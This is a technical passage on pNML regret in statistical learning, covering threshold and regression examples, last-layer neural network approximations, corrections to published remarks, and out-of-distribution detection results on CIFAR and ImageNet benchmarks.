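At a test input of 0.25, a label of 1 agrees with its neighbours. A label of 0 would be the only 0 among six examples on that side of the threshold, so the refitted model gives it a probability of only 1/6. At 0.55, the threshold can move to either side of the input, so the refitted model can fit either label perfectly. The regret is then ln 2, the maximum for two labels, and pNML gives each label a probability of 1/2.

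An input of 0.55 has the highest regret in the table, although it is not unusual for this training set. An input of 50 is far outside the training range but has the same low regret as 0.25, because every model in the class extends its right-hand prediction indefinitely. Regret measures how far one more label could change the prediction at x, and whether that change grows with distance from the training data depends on the model class. With this class, a detector that flags high regret would flag 0.55 and pass 50.

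Fogel and Feder ran simulations with the same class, drawing training inputs uniformly and labelling them with one of its models, and averaged the regret over many training sets. The regret was high around the true threshold, in a region that narrowed as the training set grew, and fell in proportion to 1/N elsewhere. When the threshold was off-centre, the side with fewer examples had higher regret. In the worked example, 100 evenly spaced inputs would lower the regret to 0.02 on either side of the gap between the two labels. An input in the gap would still have a regret of 0.69, but the gap would be a tenth as wide.

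### What a small regret means

The loss of pNML is the genie's loss plus Γ. If Γ is small, knowing the test label in advance would have barely helped a learner that had to fit all the data with one model from the class. As with sequences, this can be true even if every model in the class predicts badly. After 5,000 1s in 10,000 tosses, the regret is 0.0001 nats, but the loss on the next toss is about 0.69 nats either way, the same as for a blind guess.

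A small regret and a confident prediction don't guarantee a small loss either. At 0.25 in the threshold example, pNML assigns probability 6/7 to the label 1. If the label is 0, pNML loses 1.95 nats and the genie loses 1.79, so the regret is still 0.15.

Bibas says that the regret may let a learner "know when it does not know". This is right in the limited sense that a high regret shows that the training data and the class leave the prediction open. A low regret shows that they determine the prediction, but not that it is correct. Fogel and Feder conjecture that ERM generalizes well when the pNML regret is small. Under log loss the conjecture would need at least some extra condition, because after ten 1s the pNML regret is 0.087, but ERM would incur an infinite loss if the next outcome were a 0.

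### Choices in the refit

Fogel and Feder vary the weight of the training data in the refit by multiplying the training log-likelihood by a factor λ, so that the refit for label y maximizes $\ln p_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_t \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$. They motivate this by supposing that the genie can pick only from models that fit the training data acceptably. With λ = 1 the result is pNML. As λ grows it approaches ERM, and with λ = 0 the training data have no effect. For seven 1s in ten tosses, the probability of another 1 is 0.57 with λ = 0.1 and 0.70 with λ = 10, and the regret falls from 0.41 to 0.01. A higher λ also makes the genie weaker, so the lower regret doesn't mean that λ = 10 predicts better. Regrets can be compared only for the same λ, class and training method.

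Maximum likelihood can be replaced by any algorithm that turns a data set into a model, such as a penalized fit or a fixed number of gradient steps. The minimax proof still holds, but the genie is now the same algorithm run on the enlarged data set. If the algorithm doesn't reach the maximum, the refitted probabilities can add up to less than 1, which makes the score negative, and the guarantee relative to ERM may also fail. The method also takes a lot of computation because it requires a refit for every possible label of every test input, or 100,000 refits for 10 labels and 10,000 test inputs.

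If the analyst can't decide between k classes, Fogel and Feder compute pNML for each class, take the highest probability that any class gives each label, and normalize again. This adds at most ln k to the regret for the class whose refit gives the true label the highest probability. For the ten tosses, let one class contain only the fair coin and the other all coins. The highest probabilities are 2/3 for a 1 and 1/2 for a 0, which sum to 7/6, so the added regret is ln(7/6), or 0.15 nats. This is below the limit of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but more than the 0.087 nats from not knowing which coin to use. Over a long sequence, the regret added by using several classes is spread over many symbols, but here it all falls on a single prediction.

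### Is the genie unfairly handicapped?

Fogel and Feder raise an objection to their own criterion. The learner knows which example is the test and the genie does not, so the comparison may be unfair to the genie. The solution may also depend too heavily on one particular input. Their alternative is *leave-one-out regret*, the average over held-out examples described earlier. If the whole data set has N examples and $\hat\theta$ is the best model for all of them, the regret of a learner q is

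$$R_{\mathrm{loo}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p_{\hat\theta}(y_t \mid x_t)}{q(y_t \mid x_t;\ \text{all other examples})}.$$

The reference now has to do well on average over all the examples, which is what its model was fitted to do. Fogel and Feder (2018) couldn't find the minimax learner for this criterion, but they gave two upper bounds on its regret. The first is the logarithm of the Shtarkov sum for the labels, divided by the number of examples. The second is the pNML regret averaged over the held-out examples. For eleven coin tosses, these bounds are 0.144 and 0.087 nats.

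By November 2025, Fogel and Feder had solved the problem for outcomes without inputs, at least to leading order. They prove that the minimax learner must have the same regret on every sequence. The add-one rule has this property. If a symbol occurs v times in N, the rule gives each held-out occurrence probability v/(N + m − 1), while the best model gives it v/N, so the regret is ln(1 + (m − 1)/N) on every sequence. For eleven tosses this is again 0.087. pNML is the add-one rule here, so the objection makes no difference for coins.

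The paper also explains why this is about twice the regret in the stochastic setting. If eight of eleven tosses are 1s, holding out a 1 lowers the share of 1s in the remaining data from 0.73 to 0.70, and holding out a 0 lowers the share of 0s from 0.27 to 0.20. The held-out symbol is always under-represented in the training data, whereas random sampling errors go in both directions and cancel to first order.

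When each model gives each of N inputs a definite label, Fogel and Feder use a graph. Each node is a labelling of the N inputs that some model produces, and an edge joins two labellings that differ on one input. If that input is held out, the other labels don't determine its label, so the learner has to divide the probability between the two ends of the edge. Thresholds on N different inputs form a chain in which each labelling has at most two neighbours. If the learner gives each end of every edge probability one half, its regret is at most (2 ln 2)/N, or 0.0014 nats for 1,000 examples.

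### A simple class that pNML cannot learn

Suppose each model in a class gives label 1 to one particular input and label 0 to all others, every training label is 0, and the test input is new. If the test input is added with label 1, the refit selects the model that gives label 1 to that input. If it is added with label 0, the refit selects a model that gives label 1 to an input outside the data. Each label gets probability 1 from its own refitted model, so pNML predicts one half for each. Fogel and Feder (2025) show that the regret stays at ln 2 however many training examples there are. The variant that normalizes the likelihood of the whole data set fails in the same way.

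Leave-one-out regret leads to a more sensible prediction. With 1,000 examples, the learner can assign probability 1/1,000 to the label 1 if every other label is 0, and probability 0 if one of them is a 1. On all-0 data its regret is 0.001 nats. If one label is a 1, the learner loses ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, when that example is the test input and nothing when any other example is, so its average regret is 0.0069 nats. For N examples, regret of this order, (ln N)/N, is the best possible for this class.

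The better learner depends on how the test input was chosen. If an adversary makes the new input the exception, pNML loses 0.69 nats and the leave-one-out learner loses 6.9. If the test could equally well have been any of the 1,000 examples, pNML wastes almost all of the information in the data. The leave-one-out average treats the examples as interchangeable, even though it assumes no distribution for their values. An out-of-distribution input is by definition not interchangeable with the training examples, so a low average doesn't guarantee a low loss on that input.

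Pure pNML regret is also useless as a detection score for this class, because every new input gets the maximum regret when all the training labels are 0. Any class that can change its prediction at one input without affecting its fit elsewhere has this problem, including a neural network large enough to memorize an extra example with any label. A usable score for such a network has to limit the refit, for example to a few training steps.

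The general leave-one-out bound for classes of finite VC dimension assumes that all inputs are different. Fogel and Feder leave open whether the bound holds with repeated inputs, which classes allow the faster rate of 1/N, and what happens when several examples are held out together.

### Batch universal prediction

In an October 2026 paper, Bondaschi and Gastpar consider a longer test input. The learner has n training sequences of ℓ symbols each and must predict another sequence of ℓ symbols, updating its forecasts as the symbols arrive. The motivation is language models, which train on many sequences and then predict new ones. Unlike pNML, the theory is stochastic. It assumes that all n + 1 sequences are drawn independently from the same source, and the regret is an average over the data.

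For coins, the minimax regret on the entire test sequence is about ½ ln(1 + 1/n) nats, a result that Bondaschi and Gastpar credit to Fogel and Feder. This is 0.35 nats with one training sequence and 0.05 with ten. For long sequences, the regret hardly depends on the sequence length ℓ, because longer training sequences offset the longer test sequence. Without training data, the regret would grow as ½ ln ℓ.

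Bondaschi and Gastpar also study binary Markov sources, where each symbol depends on the previous one, assuming that n and ℓ are both large and that no transition probability is near 0 or 1. Each unknown parameter adds 1/(2n) nats to the regret, so the two transition probabilities add 1/n in total. If the probability of the first symbol is a separate unknown, it adds another 1/(2n), even when the sequences are very long, because each sequence provides only one observation of it.

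The best constant to add to the counts depends on the criterion. The add-one rule, which is pNML for coins, has a worst-case average regret of about ln(1 + 1/n), twice the minimax value. Bondaschi and Gastpar show that adding slightly more than one half, at most 0.51, gives a regret within 2% of the minimax value. When n is 10, the two rules' worst-case regrets differ by only 0.05 nats over the whole test sequence, so the choice of constant matters much less than the assumption that the test sequence comes from the same source as the training data.

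## Computing the regret for regression models and neural networks

pNML refits the model for every possible label, which takes a lot of computation for neural networks and is impossible when the label can be any real number. For linear regression, an exact formula replaces the refits. Researchers have adapted this formula to the last layer of a neural network, but the adaptation relies on approximations, and some published statements about it are wrong.

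### Linear regression with known noise

Suppose each label y is Gaussian with mean $x^\top\theta$ and a known standard deviation σ, where x is the vector of input features and θ is an unknown vector of coefficients. Let the rows of the matrix X be the training inputs, $\hat\theta$ the least-squares fit, and $\hat y = x^\top\hat\theta$ its prediction at the test input. Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *A New Look at an Old Problem*, derive the regret from recursive least squares, a standard method for updating a fit when one more example arrives. With $s = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$, adding the example (x, y) changes the coefficients to

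$$\hat\theta(y) = \hat\theta + \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x}{1+s}\,(y-\hat y).$$

Multiplying by $x^\top$ shows that the prediction at x moves a share s/(1 + s) of the way from $\hat y$ to y. The remaining error is $(y-\hat y)/(1+s)$, so the refitted model gives y the density

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\sigma^2(1+s)^2}\right).$$

As a function of y, this curve is as high as an ordinary Gaussian density but 1 + s times as wide, so the area under it is 1 + s instead of 1. The pNML regret is the logarithm of that area:

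$$\Gamma = \ln\left(1 + x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x\right).$$

For example, 100 training inputs at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1) make $X^\top X$ a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1.

| Test input | s | Share of the way the prediction moves | pNML regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| (0, 3) | 9 | 0.90 | 2.303 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The input (10, 0) is far outside the training range, but it has the same regret as the training input (0, 1), because a hundred examples determine the first coefficient well and only one determines the second. The regret has no upper limit here, whereas with m possible labels it can't exceed ln m. It also grows as the input gets larger, because any error in a coefficient then has a larger effect on the prediction, unlike in the threshold model, where an input of 50 had a low regret.

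The formula contains neither σ nor the training labels, so a straight line fitted to curved data gets the same regrets as one fitted to data that lie on a line.

The pNML forecast is a Gaussian with mean $\hat y$ and standard deviation σ(1 + s). The formulas in the 2019 paper and Bibas's thesis give this standard deviation, although both conclude that the variance grows by the factor 1 + s. The forecast is wider than the usual Bayesian one, whose standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1+s}$ under a flat prior. At (0, 3), the standard deviation is 10σ for pNML and 3.2σ for the Bayesian forecast. The extra width limits the regret when the label is far from the prediction. If the label at (0, 1) is 5σ away from $\hat y$, ERM has a regret of 9.4 nats, while pNML has a regret of 0.69 nats, as it does for any label at that point.

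Statisticians already use a quantity called leverage to find unusual inputs in a regression, and Bibas and colleagues note that their measure is similar. The share s/(1 + s) is exactly the leverage of the test input once it has joined the training set, and the regret is minus the logarithm of one minus this leverage. For linear regression, pNML therefore gives leverage a new interpretation as a minimax regret, but a detector based on the regret ranks test inputs in the same order as one based on leverage.

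### More parameters than training examples

Suppose the training set has only the 100 inputs at (1, 0), so it contains no information about the second coefficient. At the test input (0, 1), the refit can match any label exactly by changing that coefficient, without affecting the fit to the training data. Every y then gets the same density, so the area is infinite. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* notes the same failure for NML with a single observation. When there are more parameters than training examples, at least one direction has no data, and *Beyond Ridge Regression for Distribution-Free Data* (2022) concludes that the pNML regret is then infinite and unusable.

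The regret at (1, 0) is still 0.010, because the training data determine the prediction there. The 2019 paper argues from such cases that a model with more parameters than data can generalize if the test input lies mostly in well-covered directions. Without some limit on the coefficients, this condition is not enough, because the regret is infinite even at (1, 0.001).

The simplest limit is a ridge penalty, which adds $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the squared error and replaces $X^\top X$ with $X^\top X + \lambda I$ in the regret formula. The regret at (1, 0.001) is 0.020 with λ = 10⁻⁴ and 4.6 with λ = 10⁻⁸. For inputs with a component in a direction the training data do not cover, the score can depend largely on the analyst's choice of λ. In simulations, Bibas and colleagues fitted polynomials to three or ten random points and found that the regret was low near the training points and rose away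 from them. A larger λ lowered the regret everywhere, but only because it restricted the genie more.

Bibas and Feder proposed a limit in 2021 that needs no tuning. When many coefficient vectors fit the training data perfectly, the *minimum-norm solution* is the shortest of them. They allow only models whose coefficient vector is no longer than this one. Bibas explains in his thesis why this restricts the refit. If $x_\perp$ is the part of the test input outside the directions covered by the training inputs, then fitting the label y as well as all the training data requires a squared length of

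$$\|\theta^*_{N+1}\|^2 = \|\theta^*_N\|^2 + \frac{(y - x^\top\theta^*_N)^2}{\|x_\perp\|^2},$$

where $\theta^*_N$ is the minimum-norm solution for the training set. Only the label that $\theta^*_N$ itself predicts requires no extra length. To get closer to any other label, the genie has to fit the training data less well, so the density falls off and the area becomes finite.

Bibas gives an upper bound for the regret of this class:

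$$\Gamma \le \ln\left[(1+s)\left(1+2\|x_\perp\|^2\right) + 3\left(\frac{\|x_\perp\|^2\,\theta_N^{*\top}(X^\top X)^{+}\theta^*_N}{\pi\sigma^2}\right)^{1/3}\right],$$

where $(X^\top X)^+$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions that have data, and s uses it too. With 100 training examples at (1, 0), all with label 1, and σ = 1, the bound at (0, 1) is 1.24 nats. Computing the integral numerically gives a regret of about 0.20, so the bound is loose here, but both are finite.

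The genie has more freedom when the minimum-norm solution has a larger norm. Bibas fitted cosine curves to eight points and found a higher regret with 10 parameters, where the norm was 295,552, than with 20 or 50, where it was 0.15 and 0.04 respectively. He also varied the training set size on public data sets. The test loss and the regret both peaked when the numbers of examples and parameters were equal, then fell as the ratio of parameters to examples rose further, a pattern known as double descent. On ship propulsion data, the 80% of test cases with the lowest regret had an average log loss of 1.12, compared with 1.8 for all test cases.

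A third remedy weights each model by a *luckiness function*, which, like a prior, favours some models in advance. Bibas uses $w(\theta) = \exp(-\lambda\|\theta\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which makes the genie's refit a ridge regression, and includes this weight in the regret. The resulting forecast is still Gaussian, but its mean is closer to zero than the ridge prediction. In the example with $X^\top X$ = diag(100, 1) and λ = 1, using this mean shrinks the ridge prediction by 1% at (1, 0), by 60% at (0, 1) and by 85% at (0, 3).

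This method had a lower squared error than ridge regression on 48 of 50 public data sets, but the median improvement was only 1%. Bibas also tried it on four data sets where the test data differ systematically from the training data. In one, the training set has only red wines and the test set only white wines, and the typical error was 0.73, compared with 0.99 for ridge regression and 0.77 for the best rival method. On the other three, the differences from the best rival were within the reported error margins.

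One demonstration in the thesis is misleading. It compares the luckiness method with ridge regression, using λ = 10⁻⁹, on test inputs that lie entirely in directions without training data. The luckiness method predicts 0, while the reported ridge predictions range from −60 to 100. But the ridge coefficient vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the exact ridge prediction for these test inputs is also 0. The reported spread is probably rounding error, magnified by the tiny λ.

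### A formula for the last layer

In a neural network classifier, the earlier layers turn an image into a vector of features x, called its *embedding*. The last layer has a weight vector $\theta_i$ for each of C labels and gives label i the score $\theta_i^\top x$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{\theta_i^\top x}/S$, where S is the sum of $e^{\theta_j^\top x}$ over all labels. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, keep the embeddings fixed and apply the recursive least-squares update to the last layer only. The derivation has four steps:

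1. Compute the share t of the way that a least-squares refit would move a prediction towards its target. As in regression, t = s/(1 + s), with s now based on the training embeddings. If x has any component outside the directions they cover, t = 1. The paper writes t as $x^\top g$.
2. Choose a label c. Its current score is $\ln(p_c S)$. If S did not change, the label would have probability 1 at a score of ln S, so ln S is the target.
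3. Move the score a share t of the way to the target, which gives $\ln S + (1-t)\ln p_c$.
4. Leave the other labels' scores unchanged and apply the softmax again.

The exponentials are now $S p_c^{1-t}$ for label c and $S(1-p_c)$ for all the other labels together. The refitted probability of c is therefore

$$\frac{p_c^{1-t}}{p_c^{1-t} + 1 - p_c} = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_c^{\,t}(1-p_c)},$$

and the regret is the logarithm of the sum over labels:

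$$\Gamma = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{C} \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_i^{\,t}(1-p_i)}.$$

With two labels, the formula gives these regrets in nats:

| ERM probabilities | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.158 | 0.288 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.152 | 0.361 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.405 |

The formula applies to any trained softmax classifier. It requires one pass of the training set through the network and one matrix inversion. After that, computing the regret for a test input requires only its embedding and the network's output probabilities.

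For small t, the formula simplifies to

$$\Gamma \approx t \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\ln\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

This is the product of an input's leverage and an entropy-like measure of the classifier's uncertainty. An input can have a high score because its embedding points in an unusual direction, because the classifier is undecided, or for both reasons. Values of t are usually small for familiar inputs, because the average s over the training embeddings equals the number of features divided by the number of training examples. With 500 features and 50,000 images, that average is 0.01.

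Because the score is close to a product, an unusual input can still get a low score if the classifier is confident. Bibas and colleagues show this on a small data set of flower measurements with two classes. The regret is low in two regions without training data, because the classifier is confident there, and high in two other empty regions where it is not.

Bibas and colleagues rescale all embeddings to length 1 before computing t, a step that does not come from the theory. A longer embedding has a larger t, and they found that unfamiliar images tend to have shorter embeddings than familiar ones, which would lower their scores without rescaling. The choice relies on the observed behaviour of unfamiliar images, although the formula itself requires no examples of them.

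### Errors in the published remarks

The 2021 paper follows the formula with four remarks. The first, that the regret goes to zero as t does, is correct. The second gives the limit at t = 1 as the logarithm of a sum of terms $1/(2-p_i^2)$, but substituting t = 1 into the formula gives terms $p_i/(p_i + p_i(1-p_i))$, which simplify to $1/(2-p_i)$. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the printed limit is 0.295 instead of 0.361.

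The regret can rise as the training set grows, contrary to the third remark. If the embeddings stay fixed, adding data can't increase t, but it can make the classifier less certain. For example, if new examples lower t from 0.5 to 0.4 and change the probabilities from 0.999 and 0.001 to 0.5 each, the regret rises from 0.029 to 0.129.

According to the fourth remark, an input far from the decision boundary has zero regret whatever the direction of its embedding, because ERM gives one label a probability of 1. This is true only if t is below 1. At t = 1, the most confident prediction has the highest regret, as the last column of the table shows. Even when t is below 1, the regret can fall slowly as confidence rises. At t = 0.9, it is still 0.29 for probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001. The remark therefore understates what the score can detect, since the score can still pick out an input whose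 embedding lies in a direction with no training data when the prediction is confident.

According to an appendix to the paper, which plots the regret against t, all the curves reach the maximum when t is above 6. But t can't exceed 1, since it is either s/(1 + s) or exactly 1. The largest regret the formula can give is therefore ln((C + 1)/2), not ln C. For two labels, this is 0.405.

Bibas's thesis repeats the incorrect limit and the claim of zero regret. It leaves out the sentence about values above 6 and adds a warning that the update is a step towards the best solution for the enlarged data set, not the exact solution. None of these errors affects a score computed from the main formula.

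The case t = 1 also causes a practical problem. An embedding inside the covered directions may have a t of 0.01, but adding even a tiny component outside them makes t jump to 1. Rounding errors can therefore affect the score by changing which directions the software treats as having no data. A small ridge penalty removes the jump, but the score then depends on λ, as in regression.

### What the approximations leave of the guarantee

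The last-layer formula differs from an exact pNML refit in several ways:

- **Squared error replaces log loss.** The recursive update is exact for least squares, but standard training fits a softmax layer by log loss. Bibas and colleagues justify the change by having the genie choose from a family of Gaussian models, where the two criteria agree. The final formula nevertheless adds up softmax probabilities, so the genie chooses its model by one criterion and is judged by another.
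- **The features stay fixed.** Refitting the whole network could also change the embeddings.
- **The target uses the old value of S.** Raising one label's score increases S, so even a full step to the target gives the label a probability of $1/(2-p_c)$ instead of 1.
- **Only one label's weights move.** A real refit would also lower the scores of the other labels.

For an embedding with a component in an uncovered direction, an exact refit of the last layer under log loss could bring the probability of any label as close to 1 as desired without changing the training predictions. The exact regret would then be ln C, or 0.69 for two labels, so the formula's value of at most 0.405 is too low. But an exact refit would often be less useful. If a linear boundary can separate the training embeddings perfectly, and can still do so after the test input is added with either label, each refit gives its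 label a probability approaching 1 and the regret is at its maximum, which can happen even for an ordinary input. The approximations prevent this by allowing only a limited step.

The minimax proof still applies to the formula, but with a weaker reference. The proof requires only one number for each label, so normalizing the formula's probabilities gives the minimax learner against a reference that takes this particular step towards the true label. The step gives a valid softmax model, but generally not the one that best fits all the data. The formula never gives a label a lower probability than ERM does, so the regret is never negative and the normalized forecast's log loss exceeds ERM's by at most Γ. The proof does not bound the regret against the best last layer or imply that unfamiliar inputs will have high scores.

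### Refitting the network for each label

Bibas, Fogel and Feder (2019), in *Deep pNML*, follow the original procedure more closely. They first train a network in the usual way. Then, for each label of a test image, they refit this network for a few more epochs (passes through the data). In their main experiment, on the CIFAR-10 image set, the refit lasted 10 epochs and changed only the last block of layers and the final layer.

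| Learner | Accuracy | Mean log loss | Standard deviation of log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.83% | 0.194 | 0.822 |
| Deep pNML | 91.84% | 0.167 | 0.314 |
| Genie | 98.75% | 0.027 | 0.231 |

The paper's plots use base-10 logarithms, and the table appears to do the same. If so, the average regret, the difference between the second and third rows, is 0.14, or 0.32 nats. Deep pNML chooses almost the same labels as ERM but avoids many of ERM's very large losses. The table includes no recalibrated network, so it doesn't show whether a simpler correction for overconfidence would have worked as well.

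ERM misclassified 817 of the 10,000 test images, while the genie misclassified only 125. For most of ERM's errors, adding the test image with its correct label and training for a few epochs was enough to change the prediction. Many of the unreliable predictions had a high regret. Among the roughly 70% of images with a regret below 0.23 in base-10 units, pNML classified 99% correctly.

Bibas and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones and trained the network until it fitted every label. The average regret rose from 0.49 with no random labels to 0.81 with 20%, then stayed between 0.86 and 0.91 for higher shares. The regret could therefore be used to detect that labels were wrong, but it gave little indication of how many. When all the labels were random, pNML's average loss was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for ERM. If these losses are also in base 10, giving each of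 the ten labels equal probability would have given a loss of 1, lower than either.

The main drawback of Deep pNML is the amount of computation it needs. Training for 10 epochs with each of 10 labels takes 100 passes through the training set for every test image, while the initial training of the whole network took 200. Bibas's thesis describes a version that needs less computation because it keeps the embeddings fixed and retrains only the last layer for each label, under log loss. With 100 labels processed in parallel on one graphics processor, a single test image took 26 seconds, so 10,000 images would take about three days.

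*Amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (Zhou and Levine, 2020) summarizes the training set once, as an approximate probability distribution over the network's weights, so it does not have to return to the training data for each test input. Bibas and colleagues (2021) describe the method as a tractable approximation to pNML based on approximate Bayesian inference. The refit for each label balances the probability of that label against how plausible the new weights are under the summary. In linear regression with known noise, a Gaussian summary is exact because the training loss is quadratic in the coefficients, and the refit agrees with recursive least squares. A neural network's training loss is not quadratic, so the regret depends on how well the summary describes the loss near the refitted weights.

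Pesso, Bibas and Feder (2021) change the input instead of the network to defend against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a classifier give the wrong answer. According to Bibas's thesis, the defender makes a small change to the received image for each possible label, pushing the classifier towards that label, then compares the resulting probabilities to choose a prediction. Because the weights stay fixed, the reference learner differs from the usual pNML genie. A high regret here means that small changes to the image could produce several different labels.

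| Method | What changes for each assumed label | Work for each test input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact linear regression | All coefficients | One formula |
| Last-layer formula | One label's weights, by a single step | One formula |
| Retrained last layer | All weights in the last layer | One training run per label |
| Deep pNML | The last block and the final layer | One run of further training per label |
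| Amortized conditional NML | Network weights, with a summary in place of the training data | One optimization per label |
| Pesso, Bibas and Feder | The input image | One targeted change to the image per label |

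## Flagging unfamiliar inputs to a trained classifier

The last-layer formula gives a regret for every input to a trained classifier, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can use that regret as its score. Bibas and colleagues tested such a detector in 2021 and reported large improvements over earlier ones. In later tests by other researchers, it did well on some types of network and was unremarkable on others.

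### The scoring procedure

The detector needs a trained softmax classifier and its training images, but no examples of unfamiliar inputs. The analyst first prepares the detector:

1. Run every training image through the network and save its embedding, the vector of features that enters the last layer.
2. Divide each embedding by its length, so that all embeddings have length 1.
3. Compute the correlation matrix of the scaled embeddings and invert it.

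Scoring a test input then takes three more steps:

4. Run the input through the network, save its class probabilities, and scale its embedding to length 1.
5. Use the inverted matrix to compute t, the share of the way that a refit would move a prediction towards its target.
6. Put t and the class probabilities into the last-layer formula to get the regret.

The score is useful only if the training embeddings leave some directions almost empty. Bibas and colleagues checked this by plotting the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much the training embeddings extend in each direction. For a network trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the first 50 eigenvalues make up most of the total, and then the eigenvalues drop by a factor of about 1,000. The quantity s, from which t is computed, is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so it is about 1,000 times as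 large for an embedding in a nearly empty direction. The eigenvalues are more even for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects, so s differs less between familiar and unfamiliar directions.

### Why the length of an embedding matters

Step 2 corrects for the shorter embeddings that Bibas and colleagues observed for OOD images. Without this step, s grows with the square of an embedding's length, so a short embedding gets a low score in almost any direction.

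Suppose a training set has 1,000 embeddings of length 2, with 990 pointing along the first feature and 10 along the second. One test input has the typical embedding (2, 0). Another has the embedding (0, 0.2), which points in the rare direction and is a tenth as long. The classifier gives both inputs class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without scaling, both inputs have a t of 0.001 and a regret of 0.0002 nats, so the detector can't distinguish them. With scaling, the typical input's regret is still 0.0002, but the other input's t rises to 0.09 and its regret rises to 0.021, about a hundred times that of the typical input.

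Bibas and colleagues published no results without scaling, so their tests don't show how much it helped. Better evidence exists for a related score, the Mahalanobis distance. To compute it, a detector averages the training embeddings of each class and estimates a single covariance matrix for the spread around these averages. The score is a test embedding's squared distance to the nearest class average, relative to that spread. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared this score with and without scaling on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With a threshold that passes 95% of in-distribution inputs, scaling reduced the average share of OOD inputs missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it helped on 41 of the classifiers. On eight CIFAR-100 classifiers, the share missed fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

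Their explanation is that the Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. In many dimensions, embeddings drawn from such a Gaussian would all have nearly the same length, but the actual lengths varied widely in the models where the detector did badly. In one such model, a SwinV2 transformer, long embeddings got high scores and short ones got low scores, whether or not the images were familiar. Scaling reduced the share of OOD images this model missed from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a test set whose makers had removed in-distribution images. Detection got worse with scaling in three models, two of which were vision transformers from a training recipe that already produced embeddings of fairly even length.

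Synthetic images show the same effect. A single-colour image activates a network weakly and often has a short embedding. Müller and Hein tested three models on 17 kinds of synthetic image, counting a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images. The unscaled detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests on the three models, while the scaled one passed them all.

They also found that OOD embeddings can be longer than in-distribution ones in some pretrained models. Scaling then discards useful information. The observation behind step 2 may therefore not hold for another network, although Müller and Hein's results suggest that scaling usually helps anyway.

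The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from each class directly, while the regret reflects gaps between classes only through the classifier's probabilities. Suppose half of the 1,000 training embeddings lie close to (1, 0) and belong to one class, and the rest lie close to (0, 1) and belong to another. A test embedding halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), has an s of about 0.002, the same as a typical training embedding. If the spread within each class is 0.1 in every direction, its squared Mahalanobis distance is about 59, compared with an average of 2 for training embeddings. The regret can still be high for this input, but only if the classifier gives both classes substantial probability.

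### The 2021 results

Bibas and colleagues tested 33 different pairs of a training set and an OOD set. They report 74 results because they tested many of the pairs on more than one of three networks, DenseNet-100, ResNet-34 and WideResNet-40. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet-30, a 30-class subset of ImageNet. The OOD data were scene photographs from LSUN and iSUN, Tiny ImageNet and random noise, and the CIFAR and SVHN sets were also used as OOD data.

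They compared the regret with five earlier detectors:

| Detector | How it works | Extra data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | Flags inputs whose highest class probability is low | None |
| ODIN | Alters the image slightly to widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | OOD images, to set the strength of the change |
| Gram | Compares feature correlations inside the network with those of training images from the predicted class | In-distribution validation images |
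| OECC | Trains the network to give equal class probabilities to OOD images | OOD images |
| Energy | Adds a term to the training loss that separates the two kinds of input | OOD images |

The next table shows some results for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The share caught is the percentage of OOD images flagged when 5% of in-distribution images are wrongly flagged.

| Network and original detector | OOD set | AUROC, original | AUROC, with regret | Share caught, original | Share caught, with regret |
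|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-100, maximum probability | iSUN | 69.7 | 96.4 | 14.8 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-34, maximum probability | iSUN | 75.7 | 83.0 | 16.6 | 26.1 |
| WideResNet-40, Energy | iSUN | 78.4 | 93.6 | 30.7 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-34, maximum probability | Gaussian noise | 45.0 | 86.5 | 0.0 | 13.7 |
| WideResNet-40, Energy | LSUN, cropped | 95.9 | 95.5 | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| WideResNet-40, Energy | SVHN | 96.5 | 96.4 | 79.2 | 82.8 |

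The improvement on iSUN was much larger with DenseNet than with ResNet-34, although both networks were trained on the same images. With ResNet-34, the detector still missed about three in four iSUN images despite an AUROC of 83.0. It also missed 86% of the images of pure Gaussian noise, which a person would easily reject.

Compared with the Energy detector, the AUROC rose in 12 of 16 pairings, stayed the same to one decimal in two, and fell slightly in the two in the last rows of the table. Bibas and colleagues count 14 improvements, which must include the two unchanged after rounding. On SVHN, the share caught rose even though the AUROC fell, because the AUROC averages over all thresholds and the share caught is measured at only one.

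On its own, the regret was usually worse than Gram. It had a higher AUROC in only 3 of 25 pairings with DenseNet and in none of the 25 with ResNet-34. On iSUN with ResNet-34, for example, Gram scored 98.8 and the regret 83.0. Gram uses features from earlier layers as well as the last one, which may explain part of the difference. The 2021 results support using the regret instead of maximum probability, particularly on DenseNet, but they do not support it as the best detector that needed no OOD data.

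### Combining the regret with other detectors

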